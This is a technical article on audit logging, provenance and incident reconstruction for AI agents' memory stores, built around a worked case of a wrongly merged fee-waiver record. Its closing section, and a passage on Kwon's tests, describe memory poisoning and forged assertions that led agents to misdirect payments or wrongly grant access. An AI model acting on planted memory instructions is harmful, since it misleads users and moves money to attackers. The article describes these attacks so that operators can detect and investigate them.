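According to Google Cloud's *Agent Platform audit logging information*, the service always logs when memories are created, updated or deleted, but it logs reads only if the customer turns on Data Access logs. Google classes a search as a "data read" but fetching or listing memories as an "admin read", so an operator who enables only data reads won't have a record when an agent lists every memory instead of searching.

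Even when logging is enabled, the log may not show which memories came back. The standard entry in Google Cloud's *AuditLog* has a field for the number of items returned, but like Neo4j's result count, this doesn't identify them. The entry also has a response field, but it may omit parts that are large or privacy-sensitive and should never contain user-generated data. An operator should run a test search and check that the entry contains identifiers before relying on it.

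AWS also favors changes over reads. AWS's *Memory record streaming* describes immediate notices when someone creates, updates or deletes a record, but mentions none for reads. CloudTrail, AWS's general audit service, classes operations on a resource's contents as "data events". AWS's *Logging data events* warns that CloudTrail omits these events by default and charges extra for them, probably because they are often high-volume, as AWS notes. Google explains how to exclude Data Access logs when they exceed a project's log allotment. An operator trying to save money could therefore exclude the entries needed to investigate C-204's response.

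### How events go missing

A log of searches misses **pinned records**, because the software adds them to the prompt without a search. Letta's *MemFS* describes the current design of Letta's memory, in which the software loads every file at the top level of the memory directory into the system prompt on each turn. A sentence that appears in the inputs for many unrelated customers but in no search log is a sign of this gap. The code that assembles the prompt should list pinned records just as it lists retrieved ones.

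Text that isn't a memory record can enter the same way. Anthropic's managed agents receive a description of each attached memory store in their system prompt, plus optional instructions of up to 4,096 characters. If someone wrote a fee policy into those instructions, a list of memory records would not include it. The receipt's configuration fields should therefore also identify the version of this text.

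**Cached results.** To save time, a program may keep a copy of an earlier search result and use it again. The receipt then shows an injected record with no matching database read at that time. The copy may also be out of date. Suppose the program cached m-317 at 10:15 on 14 October and an employee corrected the record at 10:30. At 10:42 the model would still receive version 2, although the database held version 3. The version number and hash in the receipt must therefore come from the copy the program used, not from a later lookup in the store.

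Local copies can also be newer than the store. MinIO's *How memory works* describes a storage product in which an agent edits a working copy in a local directory, and the software saves it to the store when the agent closes the file. Until then, the agent may read text that isn't in any stored version.

**Memory files.** In a trace, reads of memory files are mixed in with the agent's other uses of file tools. A Letta agent works on a local copy of a Git repository, and its edits stay local until it commits them and pushes them to the main copy. A single search for lines containing "fee" may return one line from each of ten memory files.

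Software can find many of these reads by their path, since Anthropic places the stores under `/mnt/memory/`, but it can miss reads if an agent copies a file elsewhere and reads the copy. A path is also a poor identifier, because users can rename a memory and the path doesn't show which version the agent read. For Anthropic's stores, the capturing code can hash each file as the agent reads it and compare that hash with the one the service keeps for each memory. For a Git repository, the code can record the current commit and whether the file has uncommitted changes.

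A main agent may hand part of a task to a sub-agent and receive only a summary. Suppose a sub-agent reads m-317 and reports that "this customer can leave free of charge", and the main agent passes this on to C-204. The main agent's receipt lists no record about fees, and a search of its input for the text of m-317 finds nothing. An investigator would see only the sub-agent's statement, with no source attached.

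Each sub-agent therefore needs its own receipt, linked from the main agent's receipt. Docker's agent software already does part of this. According to Docker's *OpenTelemetry Tracing*, when tracing is switched on, the traces include hand-offs to sub-agents and join the whole run into one tree. An investigator can use the tree to find the sub-agent's run, but it doesn't show which of the sub-agent's records shaped the summary. The safest course is to treat all of those records as possible sources.

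The same problem arises within a single long conversation. Letta's *Agent memory & architecture*, an older guide, describes how the software condenses earlier messages into a summary when the model's input fills up. A record included at the third message may be reduced to half a sentence in that summary by the fortieth. The receipt for the fortieth message should still list the record, at least as a source of the summary.

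When software retries a failed call, the logs contain more reads than responses. The operator may then count a record as used in an answer that nobody received. Raw call counts can also mislead, since AWS's metrics count a call as an invocation even when AWS rejects it for exceeding a rate limit. AWS also recommends fetching long result lists in pages, so even a successful search can take several calls. Docker's traces include fallbacks, in which the software switches to another model provider after a failure. Each attempt should have a number, and the receipt should record which attempt produced the response that the customer read.

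**Trace sampling.** A partial trace is more misleading than a missing one, which is easy to notice when an operator looks for a particular response. Hatchet, which makes software for running background tasks, lets operators export only a fraction of traces. *Internal OpenTelemetry traces* notes that Hatchet's engine and API server have separate settings for this. An operator who exports all traces from one and a tenth from the other could end up with many traces that contain steps from only one of them. If the memory search is among the missing steps, the trace looks like a run without memory. Receipts should therefore be sent through a channel that is never sampled.

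Large vendors' audit products have had gaps too. In August 2025, Microsoft fixed a fault that had left files used by Microsoft 365 Copilot out of its audit records, according to OECD's *Microsoft Copilot Flaw Enables Undetectable Access to Sensitive Files*. An operator can list the likely causes of missing events in advance but needs a test with known events to measure how many are missing.

### Store the receipt first, or respond first

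Receipts can also go missing when the audit log fails. Suppose the software has assembled C-204's receipt and the log doesn't respond. With *blocking* logging, the software holds back the answer until it has stored the receipt, and shows an error if storage fails. With *non-blocking* logging, it sends the answer anyway and marks the receipt as missing.

The main argument for blocking is that the operator can later trace every answer customers receive. Blocking also exposes a broken log quickly, because customers start to see errors. With non-blocking logging, the same fault could last for weeks before an investigator looks for a receipt.

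If each response is blocked until its receipt is logged, the support agent stops working whenever the log does. With a log that is available 99.9% of the time, an agent that handles one million responses a day loses about 1,000 of them on an average day. Without blocking, customers still get those 1,000 responses, but without receipts. The failures will probably cluster during outages, when other parts of the system may also be malfunctioning, so the missing receipts are more likely than average to be needed.

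Storing the receipt before the customer sees the response need not add much delay. The software had every field about reads and injections by 10:42:07.655, when it sent C-204's input to the model, and the response came about 2.5 seconds later. If the software stores this part of the receipt while the model is working, the customer waits longer only when storage takes more than 2.5 seconds. Products that display an answer word by word have less time, since storage must finish before the first word appears. An agent that can issue refunds or send emails must store the receipt before each such action, because holding back the final message would not undo a refund.

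Non-blocking logging suits agents whose mistakes do little harm, provided that the software records each failure to save a receipt. The failure record should contain the response and request identifiers, the time and the reason for the failure. The software has to store it outside the failed log, such as in a queue on the local disk, ideally with the full receipt so that it can deliver both later. If that machine fails too, both are lost. Somebody also has to check the failure records. In Pydantic's instructions for collecting traces from a Letta server, a failed export appears as an error in the server's own log, where it could easily go unread.

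Another option is a compromise: answer without retrieved memory while the log is down. The gap mark can then record that no retrieved records went into the response, and the configuration version identifies the pinned records. C-204 would have received a less personal answer, but m-317 could not have gone into it.

For an agent that can make promises about money or contracts, blocking seems the better default, with a local queue so that a short outage of the central log doesn't stop the service. Setting this for the whole agent is safer than letting software judge each question, because a customer who begins by asking about a slow connection may ask about the cancellation fee two messages later.

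## Recording writes, merges and human decisions

The receipt for 14 October traces version 2 of m-317 to one session, s-1702, and one approval, d-52, which an employee gave on 7 October. But d-52 was for a different record. A background job created version 2 on 9 October and attached the wrong approval to m-317 in the memory store, and the receipt repeated the mistake. An operator who relied on the receipt would ask that employee why the waiver applied to everybody.

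A receipt is therefore only as reliable as the history of the records it lists. If m-317 has changed since the response and the store kept no earlier version, "m-317, version 2" refers to text nobody can read. If the text survives but its source doesn't, the operator can't tell whether it originally came from a customer, an employee or a program. Wang and colleagues likewise point out that when memories are stored without information on their source and how they were made, a later check can examine only what the memories contain, not what they were based on.

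### What to log at each write

The company's write log has three entries that explain version 2:

| Field | m-305, version 1 | m-317, version 1 | m-317, version 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | 18 September | 2 October | 9 October |
| Operation | Create | Create | Merge |
| Writer | Memory program | Memory program | Consolidation job, run c-19 |
| Source | Session s-1702, message 6 | Session s-88, message 14 | m-305, version 1, and m-317, version 1 |
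| Earlier version | None | None | Version 1 |
| Text | "Cancellation fee can be waived" | "Cancellation fee waived if customer stays until March" | "Cancellation fee waived" |
| Kind of content | Inferred | Stated | Summarised |
| Scope | All customers | C-118 | All customers |
| Later approval | d-52, 7 October | d-47, 3 October | None |

Both sessions were with customer C-118. Session s-88 was a chat with the retention team, which numbers its sessions separately. In that chat, an employee offered to waive C-118's fee on one condition. In s-1702, C-118 had asked about the fee in general, and the memory program inferred a rule from the conversation. The job then merged the offer and the rule into a sentence that did not accurately describe either one.

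The source field needs to identify the message as well as the session. A session may have sixty messages, and it matters whether the customer or an employee wrote the one about the fee. If a language model wrote the record, the writer field should include the model and the version of its instructions, since a fault in either could affect thousands of other records.

Wang and colleagues recommend keeping raw observations, extracted facts, inferred memories and revised memories separate. But the model that wrote a record often assigns its label too, and Wang and colleagues rank such self-reports as the weakest kind of provenance. Software can check the label "stated" without a model's help. If the log includes the exact words the record is based on, a program can confirm that they appear in message 14.

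The log should also record the memory's scope before and after each write. In 2026, Mem0 fixed two faults in its open-source memory library that let a memory's metadata determine whose memory it was. One of them could move an existing memory into another customer's scope during an update, which a log of text changes alone would have missed.

An entry should be final only when the store has confirmed the write. Until version 2.2.1, Mem0 could report a memory as added even though the database had rejected it, so an investigator could have searched for a record that never existed. Mem0 now writes to the history only what was stored.

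How a record is linked to its earlier version depends on the store. If the store numbers each version, the software can log which one replaced which. If the store overwrites the old text, someone has to infer this afterwards, as Wang and colleagues point out, perhaps from the times and the similar wording.

### The history of m-317 in PROV terms

Operators can use an existing format for such histories. *PROV-DM* (2013), a data model from the web standards body W3C, describes how things come about in terms of entities, activities and agents. An *entity* is a thing, such as a message or one version of a record. An *activity*, in Dublin Core's summary of the model, occurs over a period of time and acts upon or with entities, and an *agent* bears responsibility for an activity or for an entity's existence. A PROV agent can therefore be an employee, a company or a program. The AI agent that answered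 C-204 is only one of the PROV agents in this case.

The model also has standard relations between these, such as "used", "was generated by" and "was derived from". One kind of derivation is a revision, which turns an entity into a revised version, according to the definitions in RDFLib, a programming library that includes the PROV vocabulary. In the diagram below, arrows run from earlier to later:

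```
s-1702 ---> m-305 v1 (all customers) ---+
            d-52: approved 7 Oct        |

+--> merge, 9 Oct ---> m-317 v2

|    (run c-19)        (all customers)
s-88 -----> m-317 v1 (C-118 only) ------+                      no approval
            d-47: approved 3 Oct
```

Run c-19 is a PROV activity that used two entities, m-305 version 1 and m-317 version 1, and generated a third, m-317 version 2. The new version is a revision of m-317 version 1 and also derives from m-305. The consolidation job is the PROV agent responsible for the run. PROV's delegation relation, which W3C defines as assigning authority and responsibility for a specific activity, can connect the job to the team that scheduled it, so the operator has someone to contact.

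Each approval is also an activity, performed by a named employee, and applies to one version. Neither d-47 nor d-52 is linked to version 2, so the graph shows that nobody approved the sentence that reached C-204. The graph can show this only because each version is a separate entity. If the operator had modelled m-317 as a single entity with changing text, the approval of 3 October would seem to cover everything the record ever contained.

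The graph also shows where the scope widened. Ding and colleagues list five properties that an agent's stored state should keep throughout its life, including preservation of provenance and "scope non-expansion". The consolidation job violated scope non-expansion by giving the merged record the wider of the two scopes. Using the narrower scope would have been safe but would have hidden the general rule in m-305 from every customer except C-118. It is better not to merge records with different scopes.

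### What consolidation does to lineage

For version 2, the job kept only s-1702 as the source session and dropped s-88, which contained the condition. Zep (2026), a company that sells agent memory, explains that a single source field works for ordinary data transfers but not for agent memory. When a model writes a fact from several sources, its wording may match none of them, in which case a later text search can't recover the link. Records also merge, and new information overrides old. Zep's product keeps the original sources unchanged and links each fact to every source that contributed to it. When two entries merge, the result keeps the links of both.

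A single careless line of code can erase this information. *How Much Should an Agent Remember?* (Jayaram, Isahagian and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in IBM's agent products that extracts short lessons from an agent's past runs and merges them into guidelines. An early version rebuilt each merged guideline's metadata from a fixed list of fields. It silently dropped all other fields, including the number of lessons behind the guideline and a tag that another team relied on. A separate bug counted a lesson twice if the model repeated the lesson's number during a merge.

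The IBM team now requires the counts on all the guidelines to add up to the number of original lessons, and any lesson that the model leaves out passes through unchanged. In one experiment, 290 lessons became 191 guidelines. Of these, 144 came from one lesson each, and the other 47 combined the remaining 146 lessons. An operator can easily copy this check, but it doesn't identify the sources, so the log still needs to list every record and version that went into a merge.

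A high count of supporting lessons doesn't show that a guideline is right, either. One guideline with many lessons behind it told the agent to keep fetching pages of results until a page came back with fewer items than the limit. The agent assumed a limit of 20, but the default was 5, so it stopped after the first page. Jayaram and colleagues say the count measures recurrence, not correctness. Ten sessions in which customers repeated a rumour about a fee waiver would also produce a high count.

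Merging also changes how certain a record sounds. *Manufactured Confidence* (Kwon, 2026) tested tentative remarks on Mem0 and LangMem, two memory products that rewrite conversations into facts, and on a store that keeps the original wording. Both products turned every test remark about a colleague's promotion into a flat statement that she had administrator access, while the verbatim store did this with none of them.

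This can cause harm even without an attacker. In one of Kwon's tests, a colleague really had been promoted, but lost the role later in a session that the memory system never received. Both products kept the promotion as a plain fact, and an agent relying on it wrongly granted 69% of requests with Mem0 and 75% with LangMem. When the session itself included the correction, the agent wrongly granted none. The tests were constructed and small, with 16 requests per product and condition, but much the same thing happened with m-317.

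Across five models, Kwon found that agents wrongly granted 81% of requests on a bare assertion, and just as many when the prompt attributed the assertion to a forged "system of record". Rewording the assertion with "probably" cut this to between 0% and 40%. The "inferred" label in the write log therefore helps an investigator, but the condition about March has to stay in the record's text to affect the model's next answer.

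Checking merged text before it replaces the originals can help preserve their content. *MEMOIR* (2026), a research system, instructs the model to keep both of two conflicting statements, with their qualifiers, without choosing between them. The software replaces the originals only if at least 60% of the votes from a panel of AI judges are that nothing was lost, at least 45% of the originals' content words survive, and the merged text is no more than 90% as long as the originals combined.

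Version 2 of m-317 would pass two of these three tests. It keeps three of the six different content words in the originals (cancellation, fee, waived, customer, stays, March), or 50%, and it is much shorter. The count of content words ignores common words such as "can" and "if", which made the originals conditional. Only the judges could then stop the merge, and it would go ahead even if two of the five objected.

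A merge log should also include the batch that the job processed, in its original order. Without this, nobody can repeat the job to find out why it dropped the condition. *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (2026) found that the same set of past runs can produce quite different memories depending on the order and grouping of the updates. In some tests, agents with repeatedly consolidated memories did worse than the same agents without memory.

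**Continual rewriting.** The fee case involved a single merge, but ChatGPT's memory is now rewritten continually. OpenAI's *Dreaming* explains that in 2024 ChatGPT saved memories only during a conversation, usually on a strong cue such as a request to remember something. Each memory therefore had an obvious source. In 2025, OpenAI added a background process that learns from many conversations, and the 2026 version of memory builds on that process.

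OpenAI's example is a memory of a trip to Singapore planned for July, which the software rewrites in the past tense once the trip is over. The rewrite helps a user who no longer wants restaurant tips for Singapore, but its immediate cause is the passage of time rather than a new message. The new text may also be wrong, since the user could have cancelled the trip without mentioning it. A write log for such a system needs a value like "scheduled rewrite" for the cause and "inferred" for the content, even though the user made the original statement.

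As with receipts, storage is the smaller problem. A 2 kB summary rewritten daily for each of a million customers adds up to 2 GB a day. Keeping the links to each summary's sources is harder, because each rewrite may draw on the previous summary and dozens of chats. Anthropic's *Dreams*, a guide to a similar consolidation service, describes a job record that lists the input store and up to 100 past sessions, but not which of those sessions a particular output record came from. An investigator would have to look for this in the job's transcript, which Anthropic archives.

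In Anthropic's design, the job never modifies its input and writes to a new store, which someone can review, adopt or discard. Other operators should copy this feature. If the internet provider's job had worked this way, an employee could have compared the two stores on 9 October, before any customer saw the result.

### Human decisions as events

The log should record each operator decision as a separate event with its own identifier. The event should include who made the decision, when, why, and exactly which version it covers, preferably with a hash of that version's text. If the decision is stored as a property of the record, such as "approved: yes", the approval can end up on the wrong text, as happened in d-52. Withdrawing an approval should add another event and leave the first in place.

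The reason can provide information that the other fields don't. If the entry for d-47 gives the reason "offer confirmed in C-118's account", the company can tell that the employee checked one customer's offer and not a general policy. Without the reason, the company would have to guess what the employee had looked at.

A version history may not capture any of this. Anthropic's *Memory Versions* describes a good record of changes, including the type of change and whether a user, a session, an API key or a service account made it. But an update that changes nothing creates no new version, so an employee who reads a memory and approves it as it stands leaves no entry. The history also attributes a change made during a session to the session, not to the person who started it. To identify that person, the operator has to look up the session and may also need the company's login records.

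An approval should lapse when a new version appears, but reviewing every change would take too much staff time. At the 50,000 changes a day assumed earlier for the provider, and 20 seconds for each review, staff would need about 278 hours a day, or 35 full-time shifts. Nobody will pay for that, and reviewers working at that pace would soon approve everything. A workable rule is to require a new approval when a job widens a record's scope or changes a record that a person had approved, and to keep using the old version until someone approves the new one. A program can detect both conditions without judging what the text means, and either one would have held back version 2 for review.

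Bulk approvals need particular care. skills.sh's *Mem0 Dream*, a page for an add-on that consolidates an agent's memories, says the user sees all proposed changes before anything is modified. According to a copy of its instructions at Tessl, a registry of such add-ons, the user settles contradictions one by one and then confirms the rest with a single keystroke. To merge two memories, the agent deletes both and adds a new one with the higher of their confidence scores. The metadata prescribed for the new memory includes "mem0-dream" as its source, but not the identifiers of the originals.

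A person approved the merge, but an investigator who opens the new memory can't see what that person was shown. The log entry for such an approval should list every version that was on the screen. Updating one of the original memories instead of deleting both would also keep at least one history intact.

### Deletion, suppression and invalidation

After C-204's complaint, an employee will want m-317 gone. The software may offer several ways to do that, including *deletion*, which removes the record, and *suppression*, which leaves it in the store but keeps it out of responses. ChatGPT's "Don't mention this again" option is close to suppression. OpenAI says it reduces future references to the information without deleting the original source.

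Suppression and deletion need different log entries because they fail in different ways. If the provider suppresses m-317, the next consolidation run may still read it and merge it into a new record without a suppression mark. If the provider deletes m-317 but keeps the sessions, a job that goes over old conversations may write it again. OpenAI therefore tells users who want to remove a saved memory to delete the memory, the chat where they first shared the information, and any other source in which it appears. An investigator can't tell which of these failures to expect from an entry that only reads "removed".

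A third option is to keep the record and mark it as no longer valid. PROV uses "invalidation" for the end of an entity's existence, whereas Wang and colleagues use it for a record that still exists but nobody should rely on. The second meaning suits an investigation better because the text stays available as evidence. The mark should refer to whatever overrode the record, such as a corrected policy.

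Sources can also be deleted while the records made from them remain. In Zep's product, deleting a source removes a fact only if no other source supports it. Under that rule, deleting s-88 would leave version 2 of m-317 in place, because s-1702 still supports it. Zep also warns that the deletion doesn't regenerate existing summaries, so a summary can still contain a sentence based on the deleted source. The deletion event should therefore list the records that lost a source, so someone can check them.

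### What current memory systems keep

Wang and colleagues rated published memory systems on how fully they support the steps in a memory's life cycle. The table shows how many of the seven memory systems proper received each rating. These seven include Mem0 and MemGPT, an early design that moves information between tiers of memory. "Partial" means a system supports a step indirectly or only for some types of memory. "Exposed" means the necessary information is available but the system doesn't act on it.

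| Capability | Explicit | Partial | Exposed | Absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing | 3 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieval | 5 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Handling conflicts | 0 | 0 | 4 | 3 |
| Detecting stale records | 0 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Checking against evidence | 0 | 2 | 0 | 5 |

All seven support writing and retrieval at least in part, but none has an explicit mechanism for resolving conflicts or for checking a memory against its evidence. Only Fides and NeuroTaint, which track how information flows through an agent and which Wang and colleagues rated together, received full marks on both. The ratings are one team's judgement, with no independent second rater. But Ding and colleagues surveyed 435 works and found a similar imbalance, with researchers concentrating more on accumulating and retrieving stored state than on governing or recovering it.

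Surveys can lag behind product changes, so an operator should check the current documentation. Mem0's change history now covers much of what a write log needs. Each entry includes the type of event (add, update or delete), the old and new text, the conversation that led to the change, the time, and identifiers for the user and, where available, the session. None of the documented fields is for an approval, though a developer could put a decision's identifier in the general field for extra data.

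Mem0's new method of extracting memories changes what this history can show. According to Mem0's migration guide, the software used to choose whether each new fact should add to, update or delete an existing memory. It now only adds, storing a changed fact beside the old one, which helps an audit because nothing is overwritten. But if the provider ends its waivers, the old and new policies will be two separate memories, each with a history that shows no changes, and which one the model receives will depend on the search ranking. The operator has to add a link showing that the new policy replaced the old one. The separate consolidation add-ons can still merge and delete memories afterwards.

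Zep's *Facts* documents four times for each fact: when it became true, when it stopped being true, when the system recorded it and when the system marked it as invalid. Suppose the provider stopped waiving fees on 12 October but did not update the memory system until 16 October. An investigator with all four times can see that the waiver was already out of date when the agent relied on it on the 14th, and that the system had not yet received the change. If the record held only the date the policy ended, the agent would seem to have ignored a correction.

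The system's own clock supplies the last two times, but Zep infers the first two from the source, and Zep's *Context Graph overview* cautions that provenance doesn't guarantee that a source or a fact is correct. According to the same page, when more than 100 sources mention a person or thing, the standard list contains only the newest 100, with a flag to show that it is incomplete. A receipt that copies its source links from this list will omit the oldest source, where a mistake may well have begun, unless the software checks the flag and requests the full list.

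## Reconstructing a response step by step

On the afternoon of 14 October, C-204 phones the internet provider and asks for the fee waiver in writing. The employee who takes the call finds no waiver on her account, so the provider opens an inquiry. The table lists the steps in order, the fields each step depends on, and the most the provider could have said without them.

| Step | Fields it depends on | What the provider could say without them |
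|---|---|---|
| 1. Fix the response | Response, request and conversation identifiers | "One of our answers that morning may have mentioned a waiver." |
| 2. Preserve the logs | Times, store and record identifiers | "The evidence may have expired before we looked." |
| 3. Fetch the receipt | Response identifier and the outcome for each record | "Our memory store contains several records about fees." |
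| 4. Recover the records | Record identifier, version and hash | "The agent used m-317, but we only know what it contains today." |
| 5. Rebuild the input | Place in input, configuration versions, hash of the whole input | "The model probably received these six records." |
| 6. Trace back | Sources, scope and approvals in the write log | "The record was wrong, and we don't know how it got there." |
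| 7. Search forward | Record and version on every receipt | "We don't know who else was affected." |
| 8. Repair | Earlier versions and links to derived records | "We deleted the record, but there may be copies." |
| 9. Record the inquiry | Inquiry identifier on every search, finding and decision | "We looked into it." |

### From the complaint to the receipt

Customer C-204 remembers the sentence and roughly when she read it. Her customer number leads to conversation conv-2209, and the sentence leads to response resp-5518. This step would be much easier if the response identifier appeared beside each answer as a reference number for customers to quote.

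The provider then suspends the automatic deletion of receipts, transcripts, old record versions, and the write and decision logs. It must do this before anyone corrects a record, because a correction can cause evidence to be deleted sooner. The service described in Google Cloud's *Memory revisions* keeps old versions for 365 days by default, but for at most 48 hours after someone deletes the memory they belong to. If an employee had deleted m-317 from such a service on the 14th, the inquiry would have had at most two days to copy its history.

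In Anthropic's memory stores, old versions remain after a memory is deleted, but only the recent ones are guaranteed to last beyond 30 days, and deleting the whole store removes them all. According to Anthropic's *Versions de mémoire*, the entry for a deletion contains no hash, so an investigator also needs the version before it. The model provider's own copies are a poor fallback. OpenAI's API keeps them for 30 days by default and not at all under zero-retention terms, according to Darinor's practical guide, *How to Build an Agent Audit Trail Before You Need It* (2026).

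Once the logs are safe, the provider fetches the receipt for resp-5518. Of the six injected records, only version 2 of m-317 mentions a waived fee. An employee quarantines the record that afternoon, which keeps it out of further responses without changing its history. The correction can wait until the inquiry establishes what the record should contain.

### Rebuilding the input

The investigator fetches each of the six records in the version listed on the receipt and compares its hash with the one recorded at the time. The investigator then rebuilds the whole input from version 41 of the standing instructions, the pinned record, the five retrieved records in their original places, and the conversation up to C-204's question. This requires the same build of the assembly code, since even the line breaks between records must match.

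The first attempt doesn't match. The six record hashes agree, so the difference must be elsewhere, and the investigator finds that the standing instructions include the current date and time. When the investigator replaces these with the time on the receipt, 10:42 on 14 October, the two hashes are identical. The provider now knows, with practical certainty, every character the model received.

The investigator did not have to run the search again. In *MemAudit*, a method for finding harmful memories after an incident, Tan, Yao and colleagues (2026) note that systems don't always log which memories a search returned, and suggest repeating the retrieval when the list is missing. Here, a repeated search would miss m-317, the record that matters, because the quarantine has removed it from the search results. New records or a rebuilt search index could also change the results.

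Memory records alone aren't enough to reconstruct a response if the agent looked things up during the run. If the agent had checked C-204's account balance before answering, its input would have included the balance as it stood that morning, which a new lookup can't recover. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026), a tutorial on why agents behave differently from one run to the next, recommends replaying recorded tool results or using a snapshot of the data.

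### Why the same input may not produce the same response

Suppose the investigator sends the rebuilt input to the model, and the new response doesn't mention a waiver. This doesn't cast doubt on the reconstruction, because a model can respond differently to identical input.

One reason is sampling. The model gives every possible next token a score, and the software draws one token at random. A token with score *z* has a probability proportional to exp(*z*/*T*), where *T* is the temperature. Hydari and Iqbal use an example with four tokens that score 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0. At a temperature of 1, the first has a probability of 64%. At 0.2, the setting on C-204's receipt, the formula gives 99.6%.

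A response consists of many tokens, and over 60 choices like this one, the chance of drawing the top token every time is 0.9963⁶⁰, or about 80%. About one rerun in five would therefore depart from the top token at least once, and the text after that could also differ, because each token becomes part of the input for the next. In an agent, a different token can also mean a different tool call.

This can happen even at temperature zero, where the software always takes the top token. In Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, Horace He asked a large open model for 1,000 answers to the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" at temperature zero. The model gave 80 different answers. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, then 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City".

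The cause is rounding. Computers round the result of each addition, so (*a* + *b*) + *c* can differ slightly from *a* + (*b* + *c*). Servers process many customers' requests together in batches, and the size of a batch affects the order of the additions. If two tokens have nearly equal scores, the difference can decide which one ranks first. C-204's answer may therefore have depended on how busy the server was at 10:42, and the provider can't recreate those conditions.

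Horace He's team wrote routines that always add numbers in the same order, and all 1,000 answers were then identical. In a speed test with a smaller model, the job took 42 seconds instead of 26. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes building on this work in SGLang, software for running models on one's own machines. *LLM-42* (2026) argues that safety audits need exact repeatability but most requests don't, and proposes turning it on for individual requests.

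For an inquiry, the switch must already have been on when the customer got the answer. Turning it on afterwards makes the reruns match each other, but not necessarily the answer C-204 read. The exact model may also be gone. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) points out that cloud providers may change the model behind a name unannounced, so "support-large" in December might not be the build 0930 that served C-204.

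The provider doesn't need to regenerate the response, because it has the original. Reruns are useful for testing whether the answer depended on m-317, which is a separate question.

### Tracing back and searching forward

The receipt lists approval d-52 for m-317, so the investigator opens that decision first and finds that it names m-305 instead. The write log explains the mismatch by showing a merge that nobody approved. The investigator also follows the log to session s-88, and from there to the goodwill waiver for C-118, which reached C-204 because the scope had been widened.

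Because the fault is in the consolidation job's rule for combining scopes, the same run may have opened other private records to everyone. The investigator lists all merges in run c-19 whose result had a wider scope than at least one of the originals. The investigator also needs to check m-266, the other record from s-1702 on C-204's receipt.

The forward search identifies the other responses that received the faulty record. The investigator searches all receipts for version 2 of m-317 with the outcome "injected" and finds 14 responses to 11 customers between 9 and 14 October. Specifying the version excludes earlier responses to C-118, for whom version 1 was correct, and specifying the outcome excludes responses for which the software retrieved the record and then dropped it.

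Someone then has to read the 14 responses. In three of them, C-204's and two others, the agent promised a waiver, each time to a different customer. The rest covered matters such as notice periods and didn't mention waiving the fee. Searching all the agent's answers for "waived" would have been a poor substitute, because it would also have returned genuine waivers and would have missed an answer such as "you can leave free of charge".

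The search must also cover indirect routes. A sub-agent may have received m-317 and passed on only a summary, so the investigator follows the links between receipts. The agent may also have saved its own mistake. In the write log, the investigator finds m-371, "C-204's cancellation fee is waived", which the memory program created when C-204's conversation ended and which no receipt lists yet.

### Repairing the damage and recording the inquiry

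The provider restores the text and scope of m-317's first version as version 3, so the conditional offer is again visible only in C-118's sessions. The merge had retired m-305, which stays retired until someone checks whether its general rule is true. The consolidation job may no longer merge records with different scopes.

Restoring a memory takes more work in some stores than in others. Google Cloud has a rollback command that returns a memory to a chosen revision. In Anthropic's stores, someone has to fetch the old version and write its content back as a new one. If agents are still running, it is sensible to attach a hash of the text the person expects to replace, so that the service rejects the write if another process has changed the memory in the meantime.

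None of this undoes what three customers have read. Ding and colleagues found some form of rollback in only 27 of the 435 works they surveyed, and that count combines three operations: restoring stored information, reversing a half-finished task and, most rarely, undoing an effect outside the system. A promise to a customer is an effect of this last kind, and no command can withdraw it. The provider decides to honour all three waivers and replaces m-371 with a record that cites this decision. Its letter to C-204 explains that the agent had received an incorrect note about fees but does not mention C-118.

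To test the repair, the investigator reruns the 14 saved searches under the original customers' scopes and checks that m-317 no longer appears. The tests should run on a copy of the store with memory writing switched off. Otherwise, the agent might save another record about a waiver, and the test receipts could later be mistaken for receipts of real responses.

The inquiry needs its own record, with an identifier that the software attaches to every search and opened file. The record should list who looked at what and when, the hashes of the preserved copies, the failed first attempt to rebuild the input, and the reasons for each decision. If one of the other customers complains in January, the provider can start from the earlier findings, and a reviewer can repeat the searches to check whether they still return 14 responses.

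### Reporting a partial reconstruction

Most inquiries will have less to work with. Suppose C-204 had complained on 20 November, and the provider had kept its receipts but deleted old record versions, transcripts, write logs and decision logs after 30 days. An employee had meanwhile corrected m-317 without asking where the error came from. The report should then keep apart what the records show, what the investigator has concluded from them, and what nobody can now establish:

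| Status | Finding | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded | The model received version 2 of m-317, in third place | Receipt |
| Recorded | The receipt lists s-1702 as the source and d-52 as the approval | Receipt |
| Inferred | The text was "Cancellation fee waived" | This wording produces the hash on the receipt |
| Missing | What the employee approved in d-52 | The decision log has expired |
| Missing | Whether version 2 had sources other than s-1702 | The write log has expired |

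It would be false to write "An employee approved the record" in the second finding, because d-52 was for another record. Nobody can see that without the decision log, so the report can state only what the receipt lists.

The third finding is stronger than most inferences because the investigator used the agent's answer to guess short sentences until the hash of one matched. Without a hash, the only evidence for the text would be its likely resemblance to the answer. Wang and colleagues call a connection based on such resemblance a *candidate link*, which means that one text may have contributed content to the other but doesn't establish that one supports the other. A report should use similarly cautious wording.

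Counts also need to state how many responses can't be checked. If the log had failed for a few minutes on 11 October and left 40 responses without receipts, the finding would be "14 known responses, and 40 that we can't check". Reporting only the 14 would treat the missing receipts as evidence that nothing happened in the other 40.

### When the record is poisoned

The same two searches work when an attacker has planted the record, but the investigator has to search further in both directions. *MemSecBench* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026), a set of 310 test cases for agents with memory, includes an example of the delay between storing such a record and acting on it. On 30 May, an agent reads a supplier's document containing a payment instruction that is valid only until the end of June, and stores the instruction without the end date. On 13 July, the agent processes an ordinary invoice and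 sends the money to the wrong account.

The session of 13 July contains nothing suspicious except the stored record, and the user who asked for the payment did nothing wrong. The record was written 44 days earlier, in the session of 30 May. A company that deletes transcripts after 30 days would have deleted that session's transcript two weeks before anyone had a reason to look at it. The backward search would then stop at the record, whose session number would refer to a deleted transcript, unless the write log had kept the document's name and the passage used.

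Across 24 combinations of agent software, memory system and model, malicious content stayed in memory in 84.2% of cases on average, and in 50.3% it caused the intended harm in a later session. An AI judge labeled most of these outcomes and agreed with human annotators about 91% of the time.

When investigating an attack, the forward search should start from the source instead of the record used in the fee case, since whoever planted one instruction may have planted several. The investigator looks for every record that came from the same document or account, in any session, and then for every response that received one of those records. Developers who use Google's service can prepare by labelling each revision with the identifier of its data source.

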